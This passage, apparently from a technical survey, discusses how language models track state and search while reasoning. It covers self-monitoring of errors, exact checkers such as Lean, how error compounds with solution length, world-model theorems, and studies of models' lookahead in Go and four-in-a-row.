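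Models without reasoning training are poor at this kind of monitoring. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) examined 15,200 traces from four such models, all small and open. The models seldom noticed their own errors while writing, and they solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when they learned where the error was. Reasoning models recover from planted errors much more often, as the previous section described, but mostly on problems they can already solve.

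Phrases such as "let me go back" do not show that a repair has worked. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) compared correct and incorrect traces by the same model on the same logic problem. All three models backtracked more often in their incorrect traces. Models may backtrack more when their reasoning has already gone wrong, so this result doesn't show that backtracking causes failure.

### Search with an exact checker

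An unreliable model can still solve hard problems if a program checks its answers. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 60 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. Without a checker, the model could not identify the correct attempt. An AI system that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, can make thousands of bad attempts as long as one passes.

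This works only if the attempts are independent. A 5% success rate could also mean that the model always solves 5% of the problems and never solves the rest, in which case 60 attempts are no better than one.

If the checker tests only the finished answer, the number of attempts needed grows very quickly with the length of the solution. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 300 steps without error in about 5% of attempts, so it needs about 60 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one correct solution. At 600 steps it needs about 1,240 attempts, and at 900 steps about 25,000. If the checker instead tests every step and the model retries only the step that failed, completing 600 steps takes an average of about 606 single-step tries.

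*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a method of this kind, in which the model writes its reasoning as separate thoughts and, after an error, restarts from the last correct one. With a perfect verifier, accuracy rose by 20–40% over ordinary chains of thought. The gain was smaller when the model had to find its own errors.

Kambhampati and colleagues recommend checking the solution with an outside verifier instead of relying on the trace. That is sound advice when a verifier exists, but the search still needs an accurate state. The verifier has to represent the problem exactly, so it supplies the accuracy that the model lacks, much as a program supplied the position of the disks in MAKER. A verifier that checks only final answers also can't recover a solution that the model wrongly rejected. It can only reject bad answers until a new attempt produces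 a good one. Many real problems, such as choosing a business strategy, have no exact verifier.

### How accurate the state has to be

How accurate a search must be depends on its goal. A model looking for one solution can still succeed after wrongly rejecting many branches if there are several solutions or it can try again. To establish that no solution exists, or that a solution is the shortest, it has to be right about every branch it rules out. A single wrong rejection can make such a conclusion false, and a checker that only tests proposed solutions won't detect the error.

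The effect of an error also depends on which part of the state is wrong. A chess player who forgets that White can still castle will usually choose the same move, whereas one who forgets a queen will not. Search algorithms even use deliberately simplified states. In the maze experiments, A* estimated the distance to the goal by counting rows and columns and ignoring walls. This inexact estimate still helps A* choose where to search first, but A* never uses it to determine whether a cell is free, because that would lead it through walls.

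Work on planning in other kinds of AI supports the view that accuracy is a matter of degree. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) had an agent look further ahead where its model of the environment was accurate and less far where errors built up. This agent learned more efficiently than agents that planned without this adjustment or did not use a model.

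Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give a mathematical version. They prove that an agent that can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of how its environment changes, which an observer can recover from its choices. If a transition has true probability *P*, the recovered value is off by at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))),

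where *n* is the largest number of subgoals in a goal and *δ* is the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For a transition that happens half the time and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 0.11 when *n* is 51 and about 0.011 when *n* is 5,001. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model. When the agent has to get only the next step right, Richens and colleagues prove that its choices need not contain a model at all.

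The theorem assumes that the agent sees the true state at every step, so it shows that the agent knows the rules, not that it can track the current state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state. Neither theorem implies that the world model has to appear in anything the agent writes.

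### Accurate states and poor choices

A model with a perfect record of the state can still search badly. When a program tracked the 8-puzzle board and listed every legal move, none of the models Schepanowski and Ling tested solved any puzzles. To search well, a model also has to explore promising options, evaluate what it finds and act on the result.

In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied which moves models explore in Go problems where the player has to save or capture a group of stones. They turned each reasoning trace into a search tree and measured how much of it concerned the correct first move. Stronger models tried the correct move earlier and devoted more of their search to it. But most models searched more like a program that cannot judge which moves are promising than like KataGo, a Go engine guided by a neural network. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct move in 80% of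 easy problems when it was given four options, but in only 19% of hard problems when it had to come up with the move itself. The search-tree measure does not test whether the positions in the tree are correct, so wrong states may cause some of the poor search.

More accurate predictions do not guarantee better plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned world model on a task called TwoRoom. Their single-step prediction errors were 0.83, 0.41 and 0.12, where 1 is the error from assuming that nothing moves. With the larger planning budget, the planner succeeded 80% of the time using the least accurate version, 14% using the middle one and 26% using the most accurate. One possible reason is that the planner chose more extreme actions when the predictions were sharper. The comparison included only three versions, and they also differed in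 how much of the past they could use.

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about whether models act on their search. The researchers had 14 language models play four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board and extracted the moves considered in 9,696 reasoning traces. On average, the models looked 1 to 3.5 moves ahead, counting both players' moves, compared with an estimated 4 to 6 for people.

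Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each move from its search tree. One formula carried the values of the deepest positions back up the tree, assuming that each player picks their best option. Another used only the position right after the model's own move. The second formula predicted the moves better for every model they fitted. In earlier research on people playing the same game, the formula with lookahead had done better.

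They also deleted parts of three models' traces and had the models choose again. Deleting all the analysis of the chosen move changed the choice in 32%, 39% and 60% of turns for the three models, whereas deleting the longest analysis of a rejected move almost never did. When they put back only the paragraphs about the chosen move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in fewer than 5% of turns. Also restoring the deeper analysis made almost no difference. So the written analysis affected the moves, mainly through its shallowest part. However, some shallow paragraphs may have stated conclusions that the model reached by looking further ahead, which would make the deeper analysis seem less important than it was.

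Chen and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that models learn to disregard deep lookahead because the positions in it are unreliable. They could not test this because their search trees record which moves a model considered, but not whether it got the resulting positions right. A checker could determine that by replaying each line on a true board. If the explanation is correct, models should rely more on deep lines in which they kept the board accurate.
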